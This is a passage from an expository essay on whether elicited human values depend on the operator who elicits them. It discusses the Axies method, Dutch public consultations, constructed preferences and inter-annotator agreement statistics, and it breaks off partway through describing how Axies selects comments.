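# Do elicited human values depend on who elicits them?

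## What would it mean for elicited values not to depend on who elicits them?

Value elicitation means finding out what people treat as important. Psychologists do it with questionnaires, designers with interviews and workshops, and computer scientists, more recently, by going through what people write online or in public consultations. The results inform policy and product design. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human aims, also want these results because a system that has to trade safety against freedom needs some account of how the people it affects would make that trade.

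An operator is whoever elicits values, as distinct from the people whose values are at issue. The operator may be an annotator who reads texts, an interviewer who asks questions, a facilitator who runs a workshop, or an analyst who turns answers into a ranking. A language model can now fill any of these roles. A method has operator independence if it gives equivalent results whoever carries it out. Thermometers come close. Two nurses who take the same patient's temperature should get the same number, and if they don't, we attribute the difference to the measurement rather than the patient. People have long disputed whether values are enough like temperatures for this comparison to hold.

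### Values and lists of values

A value, such as safety or fairness, is something that a person or group treats as important and uses to judge options. Much of the research takes its account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) writes that all values share six features. Among other things, they are beliefs tied to feelings, they refer to goals that people find desirable, and they apply across particular actions and situations, which distinguishes them from attitudes and norms. For example, a person's dislike of a curfew is an attitude that may reflect the value they place on freedom, which also affects how they judge many other things.

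Schwartz's original list has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A refined version divides the same range into 19 narrower values. The values form a circle in which neighbours, such as conformity and tradition, have similar motives, while self-direction and conformity are on opposite sides. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz claims that people in all cultures recognise the ten. He also wrote *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* for the European Social Survey, a large cross-national questionnaire study.

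With a general list such as Schwartz's, operators don't have to decide which values there are, but the values are vague when applied to a particular dispute. In *What Values Should an Agent Align With?*, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2022) use the example of a move to green energy. They conjecture that laypeople would find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction, and that the more specific choice would be more useful to decision makers. Landscape preservation is a context-specific value, meaning that it is defined for a single setting. No ready list of such values exists for every setting, so someone has to draw one up for each new setting.

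The people asked about their values don't share one idea of what a value is either. Seewann and Verwiebe (2020), in *How do people interpret the value concept?*, ran focus groups with 38 people and then surveyed 1,519 Austrians. Participants differed over whether values hold for everyone, whether a person's values change over a lifetime, and whether they knew their own; one doubted having any. An interviewer who asks "what are your values?" may therefore have to explain at length what a value is, and two interviewers may explain it differently.

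*Value identification* means working out which values are relevant in a given context and listing them. *Value elicitation*, in the narrow sense, means finding out how people rank or weigh the values on such a list; in the broad sense, it covers the whole process, including identification. *Value annotation* means marking which values a text expresses, either using an existing list or to build one. Papers do not always use these terms this way. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses "value system identification" to mean inferring an agent's priorities from its choices after someone else has supplied the list of values.

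### From comments to a target

Between 29 April and 6 May 2020, during a partial lockdown in the Netherlands, some 30,000 citizens took part in an online consultation on how the government should relax its Covid-19 measures. They chose among policy options and could explain their choices in writing, which produced about 60,000 comments. Liscio and Murukannaiah used these comments to try out Axies, a method in which a small group of annotators builds a list of values with help from language software. Each annotator reads comments one at a time, works out the value behind each, and gives it a name and some keywords. The group then merges its lists and writes down the goal that a person who holds each remaining value would pursue.

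Operators make choices throughout the process. If a commenter wants to see her grandchildren again, an annotator has to decide whether the value is family, mental health or freedom. The annotator also decides when to stop reading (the advice is to stop once new comments no longer change the list), and the group decides whether two similar entries are one value or two. Some choices come before annotation. Not all the annotators read Dutch well, so the researchers had a program translate the comments into English, and the annotators worked without any nuance the translation lost.

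With a list in hand, someone can estimate priorities. A sister consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, with 1,376 participants, gives a well-documented example of this step. Participants divided 100 points among six policy options and could add comments. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, had four annotators draw 18 values out of the comments and then kept only the five that the annotators had marked at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They counted a value as relevant to an option if enough comments on that option expressed it, and set "enough" at 20. In the simplest of their methods, the score of value *v* for one participant is

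U(v) = Σ VO(v, o) · c(o),

where the sum runs over the options *o*, c(o) is the number of points that the participant gave to option *o*, and VO(v, o) is 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 if it is not. The ranking of the values follows their scores.

There is no obvious reason to require 20 comments rather than 21 before counting a value as relevant to an option, but the choice can change how a participant's values rank. Suppose a participant gives 50 points to residents organising their own energy, 30 to energy storage and 20 to leaving matters to the market. Cost-effectiveness then scores 100, nature and self-determination 80 each, and leadership and cooperation 70 each. Self-determination gets 30 of its 80 points from storage, and it counts as relevant to storage because of exactly 20 comments. If the analysts had set the threshold at 21, self-determination would have scored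 50 and fallen from joint second place to last.

The last step turns many people's priorities into a target for an AI system. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual aim as one value system for a whole society, but estimates separate systems for different groups. The operator chooses whether to have one target or several, and how to combine people's priorities. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) describes an earlier method with an adjustable parameter *p*. The method maximises total utility at *p* = 1 and fairness as *p* goes to infinity, so whoever sets *p* takes a position on a moral question. Someone also has to decide what each value means in practice, which *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) calls grounding and describes as often overlooked. For example,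 if mental health is on the Covid list, someone must decide how much one extra visitor per household counts towards it.

By this stage the early choices are hard to see. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* takes the value systems for its case study from previously published estimates. That is sensible, since nobody can redo everything, but the estimates still reflect whatever the first operators decided.

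### Two meanings of "independent"

The word "independent" has two senses in this literature, sometimes within one article. Liscio and Murukannaiah have annotators draw up their first lists independently, meaning without consulting each other. Their abstract also describes the resulting values as "independent of the people applying the methodology", meaning that the values do not change with the annotator.

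The test is whether the result stays the same when different operators work separately. If two operators have talked, their agreement may come from that discussion. In Axies' own evaluation, for example, two raters with a policy background separately judged how useful each value would be to a policy maker. Their agreement coefficient was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.74 after they discussed their conceptual disagreements and rated again. Only the 0.68 indicates how closely two people would agree without each other's help.

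Evaluators can work independently of each other and still make judgments that depend on who is judging. Siebert and colleagues asked two evaluators, both familiar with the subject, to look separately at the same participants' choices and comments and judge which of two values each participant put first. The evaluators gave the same answer on 122 of the 269 comparisons that both had answered, or 45%.

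A subtler problem is that people can coordinate without meeting. Before they began, the four annotators of the energy comments all received the same introduction to theories of value, with examples. If they had agreed on everything, that introduction might have been the only reason. A test of operator independence therefore has to use operators who differ from one another about as much as future operators will.

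### Four grades of operator independence

"Equivalent results" can mean several things, and a method may pass on one reading and fail on another.

The strictest grade is *identical lists*, where two operators, or two groups of operators, produce the same values with the same names and definitions. This is almost impossible with an open-ended method, because the same idea can be worded in too many ways. Operators who start from Schwartz's ten values reach this grade easily, but only because they have skipped identification.

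A more reasonable demand is for *matching lists*, which agree once one allows for synonyms and splits. One group might write "freedom" where another writes "autonomy", or "health" where another writes "physical health" and "mental health". Two lists match if every value on each corresponds to one value, or to a cluster of values, on the other. Somebody has to judge these correspondences, and that person is one more operator. A generous judge can match almost anything, and could match a list whose only entry is "wellbeing" to almost any other list. A claim that lists match therefore means little unless the researchers fixed the rule for a match before they saw the lists.

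*The same priorities* is a still weaker grade. The operators' lists may differ in entries that hardly anyone cares about, but they must rank the values that matter to the people in question in the same order. The weakest grade is *the same decisions*, which a method achieves if a system that uses the results would act the same way whichever operator supplied them. Suppose one analyst reports that citizens put health first, then the economy, then freedom, while another swaps the last two. The difference has no effect on decisions that health alone settles.

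Meeting a strict grade guarantees meeting the weaker ones only if fixed rules govern everything that happens after the list. If people make further judgments, they can reach different results from the same list. Siebert and colleagues' two evaluators had an identical list of five values and still disagreed about priorities more often than they agreed.

A system can also pass a weak grade for bad reasons. One that ignored people's values altogether would make the same decisions whoever had elicited them. Something similar happened on a small scale in the energy study. Cost-effectiveness counted as relevant to all six options, so the formula that used choices alone put it first, or tied for first, for every participant. Any two analysts applying that formula would agree on the top value without having learned anything about the participants. Operator independence is a kind of reliability, which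 psychologists define as how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. They distinguish reliability from validity, which is how far a measurement captures what it should.

### Whom one asks, how and when

Elicited values can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the operator, and it is easy to blame the wrong thing.

The most obvious reason elicited values might differ is that different people were asked. The Covid comments came from the general public in the Netherlands. Liscio and Murukannaiah point out that the resulting values may not be adequate for healthcare providers, who had a different stake. If a list from nurses differed from the public's, the difference would reflect nurses' values rather than who elicited them.

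Elicited values can also depend on the method. In the energy study, leadership came last of the five values in the average ranking when Siebert and colleagues used participants' choices, and first when they counted values in participants' comments. The people and the annotations were the same, and only the formula had changed. In *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel (1990) describe a similar result from two forums on energy policy with members of the West German public. The values they elicited with a formal model conflicted substantially with those they elicited informally.

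Elicited values can also depend on when people are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that preferences shift with age, with hunger, and as the moment of choice approaches, as when people plan to be patient and then take the immediate reward. A consultation held in the seventh week of a lockdown might well have produced different results a year later.

So a clean test keeps the people, the method and the moment fixed and changes only the operator. This is fairly easy with written comments, since a second group can read the same ones, but hard with interviews, because a person can be interviewed for the first time only once. Comparisons that weren't planned as tests are seldom clean. For instance, Axies' annotators also worked on the Súdwest-Fryslân comments, but Siebert and colleagues' 18 values came from different annotators using a different procedure,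 so a difference between the lists could come from the annotators or the procedure.

The distinction between method and operator also depends on how much the instructions cover. Changing the threshold from 20 to 21 is operator dependence if the instructions leave the threshold to the analyst, but a change of method if they specify 20. Writing down more of any procedure can make it more operator-independent, but the written rule may be just as arbitrary as the judgment it replaces.

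### Do people have values to find?

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) opens with a joke told earlier by the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler, in which three baseball umpires describe how they call pitches. The first calls them as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The first two umpires represent views on which values exist before anyone asks about them. On the first view, people perceive their values imperfectly, as they do their body temperature. On the second, they know them directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third umpire represents the view that people often construct their values while answering.

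The main evidence for construction concerns procedure invariance, the principle that a person's order of preference should not depend on which of several equivalent methods we use to elicit it. Weight obeys this principle, because we get the same answer about which of two objects is heavier whether we compare them on a pan balance or weigh each on a sliding scale. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic's *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988) showed that preferences often don't. Slovic describes one of their problems, about two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the programmes equally attractive. From that number one can infer which programme each person would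 choose given the original figures, and only 4% of the inferred choices went to the one that saved more lives.

An older experiment in a Las Vegas casino found the same kind of reversal with real bets. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79, and each also carried a possible loss. Players chose the two about equally often. Yet when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one asked more for the riskier one.

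The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings and drew up thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts. One was that participants might have behaved peculiarly because the experimenters were psychologists, which is a hypothesis of operator dependence. Among other controls, Grether and Plott had economists run the study. The reversals persisted, so people's answers still depended heavily on the question when someone from a different profession asked it.

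Other experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who thinks preferences exist before they are elicited can take this as a sign that careless answers had hidden people's real preferences. A constructivist will reply that the market trained people to be consistent. The experiments do not seem able to settle which explanation is right.

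A fair objection is that bets are not values. A person may be confused about the price of a gamble but clear that she cares about her family. Kanwal and Tran write that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation", but they also describe abstract values as a relatively persistent layer beneath people's shifting wants. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", sets out a range of positions. At one end, people have ready-made answers to almost any question about what they value. At the other, they have a few basic values and must work out anything more specific when someone asks. The second position fits unfamiliar policy questions fairly well. Slovic reports a study in which people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also put a price on each; 41% chose the air but priced the computer higher. Fischhoff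 went on to work on environmental questions of this sort in a project titled *Eliciting Environmental Values: A Constructivist Approach* (1997). The first proposition accompanying Liscio's dissertation, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, is that people construct value preferences at the time of the decision. This is a striking view for Liscio to hold as the lead developer of Axies, though the proposition concerns how people prioritize values, whereas Axies produces lists of them.

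*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) uses "constructed" differently, to describe values that take shape in particular social and cultural contexts. This sense has little bearing on whether elicited values depend on the operator, just as two competent linguists can write much the same grammar of a language even though a society constructed it.

If people's values exist before anyone elicits them, operators who do their job well should converge. Disagreement between operators would then be error, which could be reduced by training them better or by averaging the results of more of them. Imperfect instruments would still cause some variation, but it would be fair to expect matching lists of values with the same priorities.

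If people construct their answers, the person eliciting them matters to the extent that this person's wording, examples and reactions are part of what the answers are built from. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, whom Slovic quotes, compare survey designers to architects rather than archaeologists. The report *Measuring Labile Values* warns that where values are poorly formed, the person eliciting them can introduce random error, systematic error or unduly extreme judgments. A standard form with fixed wording should therefore give stable answers, and a free conversation should give variable ones. The stable answers would not necessarily be truer, since a differently worded form might give another set just as stable.

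All this applies to operators who meet the people they study. An annotator who reads finished comments cannot change what a citizen thought in May 2020, only how the comments are interpreted. Even someone who is sure that people have definite values can doubt that two readers will recover them from three lines of text. Context-specific values may increase the influence of an operator who asks about them, because they are less familiar than general ones and leave a citizen more to work out. They may also reduce an annotator's influence, since "landscape preservation" probably leaves less to interpret than "universalism" does.

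## How can dependence on the operator be measured?

Measuring dependence on the operator requires at least two operators, but researchers sometimes compute reliability figures from data with only one scorer. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains the problem for language models that grade other models' answers. With one judge and one prompt, the scores contain no variation between scorers, so no later calculation can separate the judge's errors from the differences between answers. A series of workshops with one facilitator has the same problem. If she brings up family every time, her participants will seem to care a lot about family.

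### Test designs

In the easiest test, several annotators label the same texts using the same list of values. Researchers can then measure how far the annotators agree about individual texts. If a fixed formula turns labels into rankings, they can also check whether different annotators' labels produce the same priorities. For example, if four annotators labeled the same energy comments, researchers could compute each participant's ranking four times, once from each annotator's labels, and compare the results. This design can't show whether operators would come up with matching lists, because everyone receives the same one.

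To test whether different groups produce identical or matching lists, several groups have to run the whole method on the same material without contact with each other, as two groups of three people did with Axies. This takes a lot of work because each group produces only one list, however many comments it reads. Two groups give one comparison and five give ten, though the ten overlap because each list appears in four of them. If the groups also rank the values and recommend a policy, the experiment can cover all four grades of independence.

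Another method is to have many teams analyse the same dataset. In *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams with a total of 61 analysts tested whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other variables that an analyst adjusts for.

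Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor their peers' ratings of the analyses readily explained the spread. The split of 20 to 9 probably exaggerates the disagreement, because two teams with nearly the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. The range of estimates is better evidence. To study values in the same way, researchers could give each team the same choices, comments and labels from a public consultation and ask for a ranking of values. Comparing the rankings would test whether the teams find the same priorities. If the teams also had to recommend a policy, researchers could test whether they reach the same decisions.

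People also disagree with themselves, and unless researchers know how often, they can't tell how much of a disagreement comes from changing the operator. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 people label 50 items for each of four tasks, such as judging whether a text was offensive, and then label them again two weeks later. On average, two annotators gave an item the same label 66.7% of the time, and an annotator repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. Since annotators changed their own labels on about a quarter of the items, most of the disagreement between two annotators, who differed on about a third, could be inconsistency rather than a difference in views. Both agreement rates are probably lower than for ordinary texts, because the researchers picked items on which earlier annotators had often disagreed.

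Repeating the work with the same operator doesn't test any grade of independence, but it provides a baseline for the other designs. Few researchers collect this baseline. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 relevant ones that reported it.

They also proposed using the two kinds of agreement to diagnose why annotators disagree, in what they call the reliability-stability matrix:

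| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Each is consistent over time** | Differing views | Straightforward item |
| **Each is inconsistent over time** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic error, or a shift in values |

This idea is sensible, but the first test did not support it. Two researchers classed the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, and the classes they settled on did not explain where items fell in the matrix. So a repeat can show how much ordinary inconsistency to expect, but it may not show why two operators differ.

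### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators, A and B, read the same 100 texts and mark those that express fairness. Each marks 20 texts, and they have 12 in common.

| | B marks fairness | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks fairness** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **A does not** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 texts, so raw agreement is 0.84. That sounds high, but two people who marked 20 texts each at random would also agree on most of them. They would both mark a given text with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes 0.68 in all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Ao is the observed agreement and Ae the agreement expected by chance,

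κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

In other words, chance left room for 0.32 of further agreement, and the annotators achieved half of it.

Jaccard similarity is simpler. It is the number of texts that both annotators marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 12 / 28 = 0.43.

Jaccard similarity leaves out the 72 texts that neither annotator marked, which makes sense if the question is where fairness appears. However, it doesn't correct for chance. Random marking at the same rates would produce about 4 shared texts and a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11, so the baseline for judging 0.43 is 0.11 rather than zero.

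Cohen's kappa understates one kind of dependence on the operator, a difference in how often annotators mark a value. Suppose that, out of 100 texts, A marks fairness in 10 and B marks it in the same 10 and in 20 others. Raw agreement is 0.80. Kappa takes chance agreement from each annotator's own rate (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66) and comes to 0.41. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, uses the pooled rate of 20% for both annotators, so chance agreement is 0.68 and pi is 0.38. Kappa is higher because it treats part of the difference in rates as chance.

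In their survey of these coefficients, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) therefore recommend pi and its relatives for testing whether a procedure would give the same labels with other annotators. They add that the choice of coefficient seldom changes the measured agreement much, and matters less with more annotators.

Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators and, despite its name, extends pi. If *c* annotators label a text and *n*ₖ of them choose label *k*, agreement on that text is

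Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / *c*(*c* − 1),

which is the share of pairs of annotators who agree. When two out of three annotators mark a comment as expressing fairness, one of the three pairs agrees, so the figure is 0.33. The average over all texts is Ao. Chance agreement is Σ *p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the share of all judgments that went to label *k*, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

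All these coefficients treat every disagreement as equally bad. That is awkward for values, because one comment can express several. If A marks a comment with safety and fairness and B marks it with fairness alone, they partly agree. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this by working with distances between labels:

α = 1 − Do / De.

Do is the average distance between the labels that different annotators gave the same text, and De is the average distance between labels picked from the whole dataset regardless of text. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. A and B are 1 apart on this comment if any difference counts as complete disagreement, but 0.5 apart if the distance is one minus the Jaccard similarity of their label sets. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances give different alphas for the same annotations, so researchers should choose one before seeing the results.

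Alpha can also handle missing labels, which helps when annotators have read different portions of a large consultation. With two annotators and unordered categories, it nearly equals Scott's pi. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this case, but Artstein and Poesio's derivation does not support that.

### Rare values

Kappa is hard to interpret for the many context-specific values that turn up in only a few comments. If two annotators label 100 texts and each marks eight that the other does not, their raw agreement is 0.84 however common the value is. But kappa is 0.68 if each marks 50 texts in total, 0.50 if each marks 20, and 0.11 if each marks 10. Researchers call this the kappa paradox, and some have suggested giving up kappa because of it.

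Artstein and Poesio defend the low figures. Let δ be the share of texts that both annotators mark and ε the share that each marks alone. When both annotators mark the same number of texts,

κ = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − (δ + ε)).

In the fairness example this is 0.12/0.20 − 0.08/0.80 = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. When a value is rare and disagreements are few, the second term is tiny, so kappa is roughly the share of one annotator's marks that the other also made. The annotators with a kappa of 0.11 each marked 10 texts, but only 2 of these were the same. Their raw agreement was high because they both left 82 texts blank.

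That is a good defence of what kappa measures, but kappa is still unstable when annotators mark a value in only a few texts. Suppose each annotator marks 2 texts out of 100. Kappa is 1 if they chose the same two, 0.49 if they share one, and −0.02 if they share none, so one different choice can halve it. Artstein and Poesio report the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's rule of thumb that a sample should be large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. That requires 125 texts for a value that annotators mark in 20% of texts, and 12,500 for one they mark in 2%.

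Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when categories are unbalanced. For values, this stability may be misleading. AC1 is 0.80 for the two annotators who found the value in the same text only twice, but that score is little evidence of whether they can find the same rare value. Publishing the four counts in the table avoids the problem because readers can then compute any measure they want.

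### Comparing lists with different names

Annotators can only agree on labels if they use the same set, and groups that draw up their own lists may not. If two lists contain the same ten ideas but have no words in common, comparing them by name gives a Jaccard similarity of zero, so someone has to match the entries by meaning first. If one group has 10 values, the other has 12, and 8 of them match one to one, the similarity is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8) = 0.57.

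Whether 0.57 is impressive depends on how easily unrelated lists would match, which random reshuffling can estimate. Suppose both groups have also marked which of the same 100 comments express each of their values. The researcher can then pair each value with the one on the other list that shares the most comments with it. If "freedom" and "autonomy" each cover 20 comments and share 12, they look like the same value. To find the chance level, the researcher shuffles one group's labels among the comments and repeats the matching, including the search for the best partner, about a thousand times. Each shuffle keeps every value as common as before but breaks any link with what people wrote.

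Searching for the best match raises the overlap expected by chance. Two unrelated values that cover 20 comments each will share about 4 on average, but the best match for "freedom" among ten unrelated values of that size will typically share 6 or 7. An overlap of 12 is still well above that, but an overlap of 7 would be no evidence of a match.

If judges match the entries by name and definition, researchers can instead shuffle the lists together with values that other groups drew up for an unrelated topic, without telling the judges where each entry came from. A judge who finds partners for half of the unrelated values is matching loosely, so 8 matches between the real lists are weaker evidence that the lists agree.

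Most corrections for chance use the same comparison of real pairs with scrambled ones. For example, *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) measures agreement between two pools of annotators by comparing their answers on the same item. It estimates chance agreement by comparing one pool's answers on each item with the other pool's answers on every item.

### Dividing up the variance

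Operators often produce scores instead of labels. Imagine that several analysts read every respondent's interview and score from 0 to 10 how much the respondent cares about safety. The scores vary because respondents differ, because some analysts give higher scores than others across the board, and because of everything else, which statisticians call residual error. If the variances from these sources are σs², σr² and σe², then the intraclass correlation for agreement, as *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* defines it, is

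ICC = σs² / (σs² + σr² + σe²).

This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between respondents. It is 1 if the scores don't depend on who assigned them.

If one analyst scores three respondents 2, 5 and 8 and another scores them 4, 7 and 10, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, even though the second analyst is always two points higher. The estimated variances are 9 for respondents, 2 for analysts and 0 for residual error, so the agreement ICC is 9/11, or 0.82. The consistency ICC leaves the analyst variance, σr², out of the denominator and is 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a consistency ICC above the agreement ICC indicates a systematic difference between raters.

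A constant difference like this can change which values a respondent appears to prioritize, even though both analysts put the three respondents in the same order. If both analysts give the middle respondent 6 for freedom, the analyst who gave her 5 for safety will rank freedom above safety, and the one who gave her 7 will rank safety above freedom.

The residual contains both ordinary inconsistency and the reactions of particular operators to particular respondents. For example, an analyst who used to be a nurse might hear more concern for safety in interviews with other nurses. These two sources can't be separated with only one score per analyst and respondent, so at least some analysts have to score the same interviews twice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) separates them for essay marking, using 12 language models that scored 977 essays three times each. Differences in overall severity between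 the models made up 16.7% of the total variance, and their differing reactions to particular essays made up another 14.3%. Researchers could divide the variance in scores for values in the same way.

Once researchers know the split, they can decide where to spend their money. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines tests in which language models judge the output of other AI systems, and some judges favour some systems. Only adding judges, not test questions, reduces the error from this favouritism. The equivalent for values would be an annotator who tends to find fairness in comments. If two annotators read 10,000 comments instead of 1,000, researchers learn more precisely how those two read comments, but nothing about how a third would.

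### How close is close enough?

Statistical significance can mislead here. With enough texts, even a poor kappa will differ significantly from zero, but this shows only that the annotators agreed more often than they would have by guessing. Artstein and Poesio quote Jacob Cohen, who devised kappa, as calling this knowledge "trivial", because anyone relying on a measurement expects much more of it.

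In a test of operator independence, it is more tempting to make the opposite mistake and conclude that two operators are equivalent because the difference between them is not significant. The smaller the study, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. Suppose two interviewers each question 50 randomly assigned people, and one reports that 50% put safety first while the other reports 62%. The difference of 12 points is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +31 points, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a very large one.

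To show equivalence, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 10 points, even two interviewers who both reported exactly 50% would need almost 200 respondents each, and the result would apply only to those two interviewers.

There is no agreed margin for kappa and related statistics. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial. Krippendorff regards 0.80 as a fairly low standard. Wong and colleagues consider fixed thresholds unreasonable for subjective tasks, where agreement is often low whatever researchers do, and prefer to compare a result with a repeat of the same task. For a decision that depends on elicited values, it seems more useful to ask how much disagreement would change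 the decision. In any case, the fairness example could not settle much, because the 95% interval around its kappa of 0.50 is roughly 0.28 to 0.72.

### Averaging over operators

If single operators are unreliable, researchers can average several. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* operators when the typical correlation between two single operators is ρ:

ρₖ = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

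Suppose the scores of two single annotators correlate at only 0.2. If we took two separate sets of 6 annotators from the same pool and averaged each set's scores, the two averages would correlate at about (6 × 0.2) / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 0.6. With sets of 16, the correlation would be about 0.8. The correlation rises because averaging largely cancels out each person's quirks but preserves what the annotators have in common.

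The Spearman–Brown formula works well in practice. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) twice repeated a well-known exercise in which people rate how similar two words are, using 353 word pairs and 13 ratings per pair. Reliability was 0.574 between single ratings and 0.940 between averages of 13, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. They recommend reporting both figures, because the first describes the rating process and the second describes the data people will use. Both figures matter for values too, because a method might depend heavily on the operator when one consultant applies it but hardly at all when 16 people do.

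But this only works for differences within the pool. If all 16 annotators tend to read complaints about cost as complaints about fairness, their average will contain that tendency in full, and so will the average of the next 16 people from the same pool. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies the formula to five language-model judges and treats the result as an upper bound, because the formula assumes interchangeable raters and the judges came from different model families.

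Wong and colleagues analyzed about four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur using the same videos, platform and form. For sadness, agreement was 0.51 within Mexico City, 0.52 within Budapest and 0.47 between the two, so it made little difference where the annotators lived. For contentment, agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them. A researcher who hired people in only one of these two cities would have seen decent agreement and had no reason to suspect a problem. Hiring more people there would have raised reliability without bringing the two cities any closer. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages of 16 people's judgments would have a reliability of roughly 0.93 in Mexico City and 0.97 in Kuala Lumpur.

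Agreement between pools can be low because people within each pool disagree, even if the pools themselves don't differ. For awe, agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was only 0.12. Wong and colleagues allow for this by dividing the agreement between pools by the geometric mean of the agreement within them. The result is 0.69 for awe in Mexico City and Budapest, compared with −0.06 for contentment in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) adds the check of repeating the task at different times as well as with different pools.

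Which pools of operators to compare depends on who will use the method. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* treats raters as a fixed factor, which is appropriate when the study includes every kind of rater that matters, in this case older adults and people close to them. A claim of operator independence also covers people who have not yet used the method, so the operators tested should differ in the same ways future operators will, for example in profession, politics, language and country.

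Krippendorff advises using at least three annotators for such tests, choosing them by stated criteria, having them work separately, and fixing the written instructions beforehand. Artstein and Poesio note that research teams often break these rules by recruiting long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know what the study is for. Even close agreement among six colleagues from one laboratory is weak evidence that a method would give the same results in the hands of the different people who might use it, such as a ministry's civil servants and an environmental group's volunteers.

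## Do two groups using the same method arrive at the same list of values?

In the most direct test, reported in *Axies*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) split six researchers who had a lot in common into two groups of three. Both groups applied the Axies method to the same citizens' comments. Liscio and colleagues compared the resulting lists and concluded that the values are "consistent across different annotators". The lists are similar in places, but the criterion for consistency was so lenient that lists with little in common can also meet it.

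### How Axies builds a list

The test used 59,461 comments from the Dutch Covid consultation and 3,221 from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Annotators don't have time to read them all, so software picks which comments each one reads. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts every comment into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software also represents each value as 768 numbers, by combining the numbers for its name and keywords. It can then calculate the distance between any two comments, or between a comment and a value.

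For each comment that nobody in the group has read, the software measures the distance to the nearest comment the group has read or value this annotator has written down. It then shows her the comment with the largest distance. For example, if she has read about lonely grandparents and noted "mental health", a comment about isolation in nursing homes might have a distance of 0.2 and one about bankrupt cafés 0.7, so she reads about the cafés next.

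This saves a lot of reading, but annotators see different comments depending on which random comment they start with and which values they note, because each noted value makes similar comments less likely to appear. Individual reading took a little over an hour on average. If each comment took ten seconds, a group of three would have read about 1,200 comments, which is 2% of the Covid comments and over a third of the energy ones. The two Covid lists may therefore differ partly because the groups read different comments. A test of the whole method should include this variation, since anyone who uses Axies will face it. However, it makes the cause of any difference harder to find.

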